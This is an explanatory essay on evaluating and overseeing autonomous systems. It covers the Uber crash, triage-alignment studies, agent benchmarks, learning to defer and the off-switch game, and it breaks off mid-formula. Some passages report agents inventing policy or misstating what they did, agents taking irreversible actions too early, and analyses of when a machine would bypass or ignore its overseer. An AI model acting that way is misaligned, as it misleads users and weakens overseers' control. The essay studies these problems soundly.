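The software never classified her as a pedestrian, which was a failure of perception. That alone need not have killed her, because a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. But each time the software changed its label, it ignored where the object had been before and treated it as new. Its world model therefore lacked the earlier positions that would have shown someone walking steadily across the lanes.

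The software's reasoning was also at fault. It predicted movement partly from the usual goals of each type of object, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along it. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the woman's path from her speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Jaywalking was foreseeable, since Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers and trained for them.

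By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had good enough information to act, but it waited because Uber was worried about false alarms. If an emergency called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking that built up too suddenly, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe.

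The software did what its rules required, so the mistake was in the rules, although it looks like one of selection. With those rules, Uber had accepted less protection against real hazards in return for fewer false alarms.

The one-second wait may also have mattered less than it seems. A rough calculation from the NTSB figures suggests that if the car had started emergency braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The reduction would have been no larger because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. The four seconds before the wait mattered more, because the software had detected her but did not correctly predict her path.

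Uber's simulation of its later software supports the same conclusion. That version kept an object's history when its label changed and treated jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians. It identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber also removed the one-second wait and reported no more false alarms than before, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, and the trade-off between prompt braking and false alarms could well return at 45 mph.

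Volvo had built another braking system into the car. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

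The last failure involved both the car and its operator. According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that the operator was not watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had removed the second employee from its cars about five months earlier. The software also relied on the operator to take over in an emergency but did not alert her when she needed to.

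The data show that the labels kept changing, but not why. The algorithm may have been weak, or it may have been trained on too few pictures of people pushing bicycles at night. Engineers could test this by retraining the same algorithm with more such pictures.

Results alone would not have revealed any of this. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and a video of the crash would have shown only that the car failed to slow down.

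### When experts disagree about the right answer

The crash investigators could compare where the software placed the woman with where she really was. There may be no such standard for a medic who can treat only one of two badly injured patients, because experienced medics would disagree about whom to treat. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's research agency, announced the In the Moment programme to deal with decisions like this. Its manager, Matt Turek, said that conventional evaluation does not work for them because it requires people to agree on the right outcomes first.

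The programme instead measures how closely a machine's choices resemble those of a particular person whom others trust. It then tests whether people are more willing to delegate to a machine that resembles them, because Turek (2024) uses "trust" to mean willingness to delegate.

The comparison uses attributes on which good medics differ, such as how much they prioritise saving the most people, or whether they favour casualties from their own unit. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a triage dataset in which each scenario tests one attribute and each choice has a label, such as high or low risk aversion. A model set to be risk-averse should pick the choice labelled high risk aversion, so there is again a right answer, but only relative to that setting.

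Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, turn a person's answers to a series of triage questions into a probability distribution. It represents how strongly the person tends to express an attribute and how much this varies. They do the same for the machine, and compare the two distributions, *P* and *Q*, by their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

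JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ D(*P*‖*M*) + ½ D(*Q*‖*M*)

Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and D(*P*‖*M*) is the sum of *P*(*x*) log₂[*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)] over all possible answers *x*. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two possible answers and a medic chooses the larger group of patients 80% of the time. A machine that does so 60% of the time has a divergence of about 0.03 from the medic, and one that does so 20% of the time has a divergence of about 0.28.

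This measure compares how often each decision-maker chooses each option, but ignores whether they agree in individual cases. If a medic and a machine each choose the larger group half the time, their divergence is 0, even if they disagree about every patient.

The early results were mixed. In an experiment with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found that alignment did not significantly predict trust. They tested two attributes, a preference for saving the most lives and a preference for patients who would recover a good quality of life. They asked about 12 questions per attribute, although they estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. In their next study, they added injury scores to make the scenarios clearer, and alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life. When they rescored the same data with a new method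 they had developed, which used a larger group's responses as a reference, the effect appeared for both attributes.

The new scoring may well be better. But the researchers developed it after the old scoring gave a disappointing result, so it needs a test on new participants.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports an evaluation with 64 military medical staff and four other attributes, including how much a medic considers patients' blame for the situation. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between an aligned machine and an unaligned one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. These results are compatible, because a person can trust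 two machines almost equally and still prefer one. The programme had raised its target for this preference from 60% to 85%, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a page by Kitware, one of the programme's developers.

In similar trials in October 2025, British medics reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, described the trials in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* in March 2026, but had not yet published findings.

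### Whether similarity justifies delegation

These evaluations measured participants' preferences, not whether patients would do better. A medic who favours casualties from their own unit may be happy to delegate to a machine that does the same, even though this could leave other casualties worse off.

A machine with values similar to a person's may still be incompetent. Herrmann (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, argues that people who delegate to a machine should weigh its values, its accuracy and its reach (the actions available to it) together. Delegating every kind of problem would require almost perfect alignment and complete trust in the machine's accuracy, but in a particular context it can be rational to delegate to a machine whose values are noticeably different from one's own.

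Suppose a medic has to choose which patient to treat in each of 100 pairs. Machine A shares the medic's priorities but misjudges the injuries in 30 pairs, so it chooses as the medic would want in the other 70. Machine B judges injuries correctly 95% of the time, but in 10 pairs it wrongly favours a soldier from its own unit. It chooses well in about 86 pairs (95% of the other 90), so the medic should prefer B. If B wrongly favoured its own unit in 50 pairs, it would choose well in only about 48, and the medic should prefer A.

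A machine can also make the same decisions as a person for different reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports an online experiment with three AI advisers built from each participant's own values. One matched both the decision that those values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. The participants in the triage studies by Cohn and colleagues saw decisions without explanations, so they could not have known whether a machine that chose the same patient as they did also shared their reasons. The difference would matter in any case where the machine's reasons and theirs favoured different patients.

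### Building a case from many kinds of evidence

Since nobody can test every case, Sparrow and colleagues suggest that developers build an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a machine is dependable enough, using all the available information as evidence. Armed forces already do something similar for explosives, which may need a less than one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure.

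An argument from a system's design can show that a failure is very unlikely with far fewer trials than testing the whole system would need. Suppose a device can explode by accident only if three safeguards all fail. If each fails at most once in 100 times, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is at most one in a million. Engineers can check each safeguard with about 300 trials. The calculation doesn't hold if a single cause, such as damp, can disable all three at once.

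For the drones, the main claim might be that they can safely drop packets without approval in daylight and away from power lines. It would need support from narrower claims, each with its own evidence, so that a reviewer would know which claim to challenge. Tests with volunteers on roofs could show how often the cameras miss people. Recordings of the world model in simulated dusk could show whether the drones detect when the light is too poor. Timed exercises could show whether an operator can recall a drone before it makes a bad drop.

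Uber's road tests depended on the claim that an operator would step in whenever the software could not handle a situation. But according to the NTSB, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones, and it seldom checked the videos that might have exposed others. Uber had no formal safety plan that would have required someone to reconcile the claim with this evidence.

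A written case might not have prevented the crash, because the people who write it can overlook a hazard. The developer usually has the strongest interest in finding the argument persuasive, so someone else should review it.

### Judging how language-model agents work

Much of what a language-model agent does consists of messages, commands and replies, which people can read afterwards. Benchmarks nevertheless tend to score the result rather than the steps that led to it. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop, and its score depends mainly on whether it completed the task. An agent could therefore pass by cancelling the right ticket, even if it told the customer about a refund rule it had invented.

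Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined such passes. They checked whether the agent followed the company's policy, described that policy truthfully, did what it claimed to have done, gave facts that matched the data it had retrieved, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. They call a pass "corrupt" if it fails any of these checks. For three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3), between 27% and 78% of passes were corrupt.

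GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its attempts at the shop's tasks, and in all four attempts on 58% of the tasks. But when Cao and colleagues disqualified corrupt successes, no model succeeded in all four attempts on more than 24% of tasks in either setting.

These figures probably overstate the harm, because an unanswered question disqualifies a success just as a false promise does. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it graded its own work as well as that of the other models. Cao and colleagues examined 131 cases by hand and found distinct patterns of error for each model, but they also found faults in the benchmark. Some tasks didn't account for every legitimate way of completing them, and quirks of the simulated customers sometimes let an agent succeed by accident. Anyone who scores the process therefore has to avoid penalizing an agent for using an unexpected but valid method.

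Language models do not always describe their reasoning faithfully, so an agent can give a convincing account of a decision that it made in some other way. *GroundEval* (2026) instead scores the agent's observable actions with fixed rules, without a language model as judge. Such rules can check whether an agent was allowed to see the information it used, or whether it searched before reporting that something did not exist. They produce the same result every time, but they can catch only the kinds of mistake that somebody wrote a rule for.

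When an agent fails, engineers want to know which step caused the failure. This is difficult to find in a long record of the agent's actions, because one early mistake can lead to dozens of later ones. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that even leading models are very poor at finding the responsible step, whether they read the whole record at once or go through it step by step.

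Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, annotated 170 failed runs by hand, marking the critical step and the type of failure in each. Their program works out constraints that a correct run should satisfy, such as "look up the order before changing it". It then checks every step against them and passes the list of violations to a language model, which picks the critical step. This improved on earlier methods by 75% on average. Because those methods did badly, the new one may still be inaccurate. For example, a method that went from 20% to 35% accuracy would have improved by 75% but would still be wrong about most failures.

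The most obvious mistake is not always the root cause of a failure. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) therefore describes a method that considers several possible failures and checks them all before choosing the root cause. In the Uber crash, an investigator who stopped at the first visible error would have blamed the software's incorrect labels for the woman, and might have missed that it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed the label.

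## When should a machine act, ask or hand over control?

A drone hovers over a flooded street, and its software estimates a 60% probability that a shape on a roof is a survivor. The drone can drop its packet of supplies, fly on, or send the picture to its operator and wait for an answer. Dropping the packet might waste it, flying on might leave someone without supplies, and asking takes the operator's attention away from the five other drones they are supervising. Once somebody assigns a value to each outcome, the software can calculate which option is best.

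### What a question is worth

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz set out how to calculate whether a program called LookOut should open a user's calendar, ask the user, or do nothing. LookOut read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment. The best option is the one with the highest expected value, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities.

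For the drone, suppose that a drop is worth 10 if there is a survivor and −6 if there is not. Doing nothing is worth 0, and asking costs 1 in operator time. If *p* is the probability of a survivor, the expected values are:

- *Dropping*: 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 16*p* − 6
- *Doing nothing*: 0
- *Asking an operator who never errs*: 10*p* − 1, because the operator approves the drop only if there is a survivor

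A drone that cannot ask should drop when 16*p* − 6 > 0, or *p* > 0.375. If it can ask, asking beats doing nothing when 10*p* − 1 > 0, or *p* > 0.10, and beats dropping without approval when 10*p* − 1 > 16*p* − 6, or *p* < 0.83. At *p* = 0.6, asking is worth 5 and dropping without approval is worth 3.6, so the drone should ask.

Suppose the operator errs 20% of the time, approving 80% of the good drops and 20% of the bad ones. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 10*p* − 0.2 × 6(1 − *p*) − 1, or 9.2*p* − 2.2. This exceeds the value of not dropping (0) and of dropping without asking (16*p* − 6) when *p* is between about 0.24 and 0.56. At *p* = 0.6, the drone should now drop the packet without asking.

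| Operator | Cost of asking | Value of asking | Asking is best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 1 | 10*p* − 1 | between 0.10 and 0.83 |
| Errs 20% of the time | 1 | 9.2*p* − 2.2 | between 0.24 and 0.56 |
| Never errs | 3 | 10*p* − 3 | between 0.30 and 0.50 |
| Errs 20% of the time | 3 | 9.2*p* − 4.2 | never in any range |

In the last row, the operator is both busy and unreliable, and is not worth asking at all. The service could then give the drones more freedom, or it could hire a second operator, which would reduce the burden of each question and probably the error rate too.

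The results depend on values that somebody must have the authority to choose. Setting the value of doing nothing at 0, for example, counts a missed survivor as no loss. If missing a survivor had a value of −10, a drone that could not ask should drop at any probability above 0.23, and asking a faultless operator would be worthwhile from a probability of 0.05. The values can also change during the day. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, and a failure to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry.

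LookOut had some options between acting and asking. When it could not work out which day an email referred to, it showed the user the whole week. It also learned how long people read messages of different lengths before they wanted the calendar, and waited that long before offering it. A drone could fly lower for another look, which uses battery but none of the operator's attention. If the designers leave such options out of the calculation, the drone will ask too often.

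### When nobody answers

The calculation so far assumes that the operator replies. If a LookOut user did not reply, the program waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This works well when doing nothing is harmless, but badly when other people are waiting for the decision.

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe describe Electric Elves, an office system that their research group at the University of Southern California used every day. Each person had a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. The first version learned from the user's past answers which decisions to make itself and which to leave to the user. If it left a decision to a user who did not reply, it waited indefinitely, while the other participants sat waiting in the meeting room.

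The developers then added a time limit, so that Friday decided for itself after five minutes without a reply. One Friday ran out of time and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered Tambe for an unwanted presentation. Other failures had more to do with what Friday had learned. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director after generalising too far from a few examples, and one delayed a meeting by five minutes almost 50 times.

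The time limit is flawed because it returns to the machine the same decisions that the machine had referred to a person. A drone that drops its packet after 30 seconds unless the operator cancels has the same flaw.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of handovers and delays. They write H for giving control to the human, A for giving it to the agent, and D for changing the arrangements to allow more time, such as by postponing a meeting. H(5)A means asking the human, waiting up to five minutes, and letting the agent decide if no answer comes. A drone following H(½)DH(1)A would ask, wait up to 30 seconds, move to a safer position where it can hover for longer, ask again, and decide for itself if another minute passes without an answer.

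The value of a strategy is the expected quality of the decision, minus the penalties for waiting for it and for any delays. The agent should take control back if the expected penalty for leaving the decision with the person comes to exceed the person's advantage in quality. At 60%, the drone's own decision is worth 3.6 and a faultless answer is worth 6 (the penalty for asking has already been incurred), so the operator's advantage is 2.4. Suppose that each minute of waiting carries a penalty of 0.5. Waiting another minute is worthwhile if the chance of a reply in that minute, multiplied by 2.4, is more than 0.5, which means the chance must be above 21%. If the water is rising and the penalty is 1.5 per minute, the chance must be above 63%.

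If the penalty for each minute of waiting and the chance of a reply never change, a machine that was right to start waiting should never take control back, because every later minute of waiting is as worthwhile as the first. In practice, the chance of a reply changes, because an operator who has not answered for ten minutes has probably left the desk. A drone that lowers its estimate to reflect this will stop waiting.

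Delays are most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. Extra time helps little when the person is very unlikely to reply at all or very likely to reply without it. No fixed number of delays is best in every situation. Users of Electric Elves took an average of five minutes to reply at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when asked whether they would give a presentation, so no single time limit could have suited all three cases.

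The second version of Friday therefore planned a new strategy for each situation, using a Markov decision process, a method for choosing sequences of actions whose results are uncertain. Because it planned ahead, it could replace a string of five-minute delays with one longer delay. It ran continuously for several months and made thousands of decisions about who should have control, which Scerri and colleagues describe as consistently sensible. The users were the developers' own colleagues, so outsiders might have been less satisfied. Even these users sometimes wanted guarantees, so the developers added rules that forbade or required particular actions regardless of the calculated strategy. A rescue service would probably want similar rules for drops near power lines.

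### Learning where the person is the better judge

An operator who errs 20% of the time overall may be nearly perfect in daylight and little better than chance at dusk. A drone designed to account for this could ask the operator only about pictures taken in daylight.

Early work on machines that decline to answer did not consider who would answer instead. A rule that goes back to Chow in 1970 sets a penalty of 1 for a mistake and a fixed penalty, *c*, for declining a case. The machine's expected penalty for answering is its chance of being wrong, so it should answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.1, it declines every case on which it is less than 90% confident.

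Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the fixed cost with the person's own chance of being wrong about the same case. Let *x* be the case, *Y* the correct answer and *M* the person's answer. The machine should defer when

max P(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≤ P(*M* = *Y* | *x*),

where the maximum is over all possible answers *y*. In other words, it should leave the decision to the person if the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best guess. A drone that is 70% sure of a picture taken at dusk should keep the decision if the operator is right about only 60% of such pictures. In daylight, it should defer even when it is 90% sure, if the operator is right 97% of the time and asking costs nothing. (Designers can add a cost for each question.)

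One way to decide when a machine should hand over a case is to train the machine to be as accurate as possible, train a separate program to predict when the person is right, and hand over the cases where the person is more likely to be right than the machine. Mozannar and Sontag object that the machine then uses part of its limited capacity on cases that the person will handle anyway. Suppose a small program could learn to recognise people in daylight or at dusk, but not both. If the operator is good in daylight, the program should concentrate on dusk, even if most of its training pictures show daylight.

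They therefore train both abilities together. The network gets one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary answers, and divides a total probability of 1 among all of them. Training reduces the following quantity, averaged over many examples:

−log *q*(correct answer) − [person was right] × log *q*(defer)

Here *q* is the probability the network gives to an output, and the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. The network can always reduce this quantity by giving more weight to the correct answer, but giving more weight to "defer" reduces it only when the person was right. The network can therefore learn that the person does better on certain cases without learning why, which is useful if the operator has information that the drone lacks.

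The method helped most when there was little training data. In one experiment, the network sorted small photographs into ten classes, and a simulated expert knew five of the classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training pictures, the combined system was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% when the researchers trained the two abilities separately. Another experiment simulated an average human annotator who labelled 95.2% of the pictures correctly. Joint training raised the combined accuracy to 96.3%, with the machine labelling about half the pictures itself. Separate training gave 95.1%, about the same as the annotator alone.

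Dividing cases between a machine and a person can also make decisions less fair than either would make alone. In one test, a program wrongly flagged harmless tweets as offensive more often if they were in African-American English. The gap was 23 percentage points for the program alone and 3 points for a simulated human moderator, but 45 points when a separately trained system divided the tweets between them. Testing the program and the moderators separately would not have revealed the larger gap.

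Most of the experts in these experiments were simulated, and their accuracy stayed the same however many cases they received. A real operator may become less accurate when answering more questions, and a drone that learned when to defer during quiet periods would then defer too much during a flood. Later work addresses some of these complications. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) considers several experts and a limited budget, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers a changing set of experts.

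### Would a machine let itself be switched off?

The designers of LookOut and the drones want their machines to ask. A different worry is that a capable machine might avoid human control, because it cannot achieve its goal if somebody switches it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Off-Switch Game* that a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is unsure what people want.

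In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to allow it. The action is worth *U* to the person, who knows *U*, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants what is best for the person but has only a probability distribution over *U*. A rational person allows the action only when *U* is above 0, so the robot's gain from deferring, compared with the better of its other two options, is

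Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the expected value. This can never be negative. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0, so its average must be at least as large as the average of either.

For the drone at 60%, the gain is 10 × 0.6 − 3.6 = 2.4, the same as the operator's advantage in the waiting example. If asking reduces the payoff by 1, the gain falls to 1.4, the difference between the 5 for asking and the 3.6 for dropping. The off-switch game is therefore the act-or-ask calculation with no penalty for asking. When *p* is above 0.375, the gain simplifies to 6(1 − *p*), the average harm that the operator prevents by refusing bad drops. It shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 1 (certainty).

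Deferring to a person can be the wrong choice when that person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car going to preschool with a toddler as its only passenger. Nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch. With the operator who errs 20% of the time, the drone's gain from deferring is (9.2*p* − 1.2) − (16*p* − 6), or 4.8 − 6.8*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 0.71. In that range, the drone serves the operator's goals better by ignoring the operator, even though asking carries no penalty.

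They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, π′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The slope measures how well the person's choices track the action's value, so deferring is worth more if the robot is uncertain and the person judges well. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

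A robot that is certain of an action's value has a variance of 0, so it gains nothing by deferring to anyone who might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. If the robot already knows what the action is worth, deferring to a person who errs gives it a weighted average of the values of acting and stopping, which cannot exceed the higher of the two. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the off-switch analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

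An overconfident machine can act when it should ask. Suppose the drone's software assigns a 99% probability of being a survivor to shapes that are survivors only 60% of the time. The drone calculates that a faultless operator's answer would gain it only 0.06, less than it would lose by asking, so it drops the packet without asking. It loses 1.4 on average each time, and it cannot detect the mistake from its calculation.

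Making machines doubt everything is also a poor solution. A drone that always assumed 50% odds would ask about every chimney. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra doubt reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

MIRI's *New paper* summarises a reply by Carey, who objects that the guarantee depends on the robot's whole model of human preferences being right. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on something weaker, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified. This seems to me the most serious objection to the result, because people most need an off switch when the rest of the software is wrong.

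Other critics question different assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave) shows that a robot may stop deferring if the game repeats, the person errs, or feedback has a cost. (In the drone example, a cost of 1 makes asking unattractive above 0.83.) According to *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), a machine might not value learning at all, or might doubt that deferring would teach it people's actual preferences.

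**When each knows something the other does not.** A drone may have seen a shape move while the operator knows that a boat has already cleared the roof. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of this situation. A person wants a machine to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

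| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. A person with version 1.0 refuses, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and a person with version 2.0 agrees. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person's answers stay the same, but the average result rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does better, so even a machine with exactly the person's goals bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time.

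A better remedy is for the machine to report which type of code it has. The person can then approve only the two good combinations, which raises the average to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. In general, a machine that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. A drone should therefore send its picture and its reasons with the request for approval.

However, smaller improvements in the person's knowledge or the machine's vocabulary can reduce the person's control. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best machine always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the best machine asks about only one of the two types of code. The average result improves from 1 to 4/3, but the person has less control. Giving the machine a slightly larger vocabulary can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues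 do not know how often such cases arise in practice, and their model assumes that asking carries no penalty, that the person is rational and that there is only one round.

Designers could rank deference above results. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a machine with five objectives in strict order of priority, with deference at the top and the task at the bottom. In the file example, such a machine would presumably always ask, and accept 1 instead of 1.75. That loss may be reasonable, because the numbers in the table could leave out things the person cares about.

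Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether machines that defer to humans individually still do so when they interact with each other. If two rivals each expect the other's machine to act without approval, each will expect to be at a disadvantage if its own machine waits for it.

### Do language-model agents ask at the right moments?

Language-model agents usually have no table of values like the drone's. How often they ask varies widely, depending on their training and the software around them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of the sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

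*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found a similar range in how often agents asked when their instructions for managing software were incomplete, from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku. The rate also varied with the software used to run the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own Codex software and in 10.5% with an alternative called OpenCode. The paper suggests this may be because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking. With OpenCode, the model often stopped after a trial run without doing the task or asking about it.

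An agent that asks often may still be asking about the wrong things. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask according to the value of the question, tested them on vague and complete instructions. Its agent asked for clarification on 86% of the vague instructions and made the right choice between asking and answering 84% of the time overall. Other methods that asked about as often differed considerably in how often they were right. It also matters whether the agent waits for the answer. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts a run as containing a request for clarification even if the agent carries on without a reply, so its count does not measure how often agents defer.

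Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built a more demanding test. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or confused three to five pieces of information in each. One database task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent could put questions to a simulated colleague, who gave the missing information only if the question was about one of the gaps. The results for database tasks were:

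| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The two GPT models seldom asked, while Gemini asked many questions that were too broad. No model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks when it had to ask.

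The agents' share of tasks solved is lower than their share of gaps resolved, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only about 13% of the time, if the chances were independent. Trinh and colleagues therefore also score the agents' questions. If *P* is the share of questions that are relevant and *R* is the share of gaps resolved, the score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has *R* = 0.8 and *P* = 0.08, and scores about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on database tasks, 0.58.

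The best time for a machine to ask is often after it has started the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task description but not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. In the office tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question about halfway through on average. This may have been reasonable if they had just discovered the gap, but not if they had been building on a guess until then.

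Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 32 billion parameters, using a reward based on their score. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other, which suggests that the model learned something general about recognising what it could not find out alone.

Sometimes an agent should not go ahead with a task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing tool or a contradictory record, so that the agent should complete one and refuse or ask about the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro,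 scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%.

These scores had little to do with how well a model solved tasks, so newer and more capable models will not necessarily do better. Some agents also recognised the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. A question would have taken the user a few seconds to answer, but it was almost useless once the flight had been cancelled. The airline's software could prevent this mistake by blocking the cancellation until the agent has reserved a replacement.

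## How do people perform when more of the task is automated?

Automation can let an operator supervise more machines but leave them less prepared to take over when it fails. For example, a drone operator might supervise ten drones instead of six by letting software choose which streets to search. If a fault late in the day sends all ten to the same street, the operator has to notice, work out which streets haven't been searched, and assign the drones by hand for the first time that day. An operator who had been choosing the streets for six drones would have covered less ground by then, but would have a better idea of where each drone had been.

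Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after Wickens's line about trees. Wickens and colleagues would also expect it among surgeons if software that helps them stay oriented during an operation fails or makes an error.

### Why a failure might catch people out

People can have trouble at several points in responding to a failure. The first two listed in teaching slides from NASA are noticing that something is wrong and understanding what it is, both parts of situation awareness. Understanding is harder for someone who has only watched the machine, because people remember their own choices better than someone else's. It is harder still if the machine does not show what it is doing or why.

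Complacency is the failure to monitor a system that is usually reliable. The slides give the example of a China Airlines aircraft that rolled over after its crew failed to monitor engine thrust. If the drones' software has chosen sensible streets 500 times in a row, the operator has good reason to look at something else, so complacency isn't always a sign of laziness.

People can also lose the skill to do the job by hand if they rarely practise it. An operator can lose track of the drones within minutes, but skill probably fades over weeks or months, so experiments that last an hour or two reveal little about it.

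Whether more automation is worth these risks depends partly on how often it fails. If it saved five minutes on each search when it worked but added an hour when it failed, it would save time on average as long as it failed in fewer than about 8% of searches (5/65). At a failure rate of 2%, it would save an average of 3.7 minutes per search. The average may be a poor guide, though, because someone could die during the lost hour. The calculation also assumes that a failure adds an hour however rare failures are. People probably monitor a system less closely if it seldom fails, so more reliable software could make each failure worse.

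### Eighteen experiments

Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the prediction in 2014 with a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation, starting with manual work at 0. They could not rank a system with a higher level of automation at an early stage against one with a lower level at a later stage, but none of the experiments required this.

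They also ranked people's results under each system, and treated two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then compared the two rankings with a measure called Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, it is

τ = (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*),

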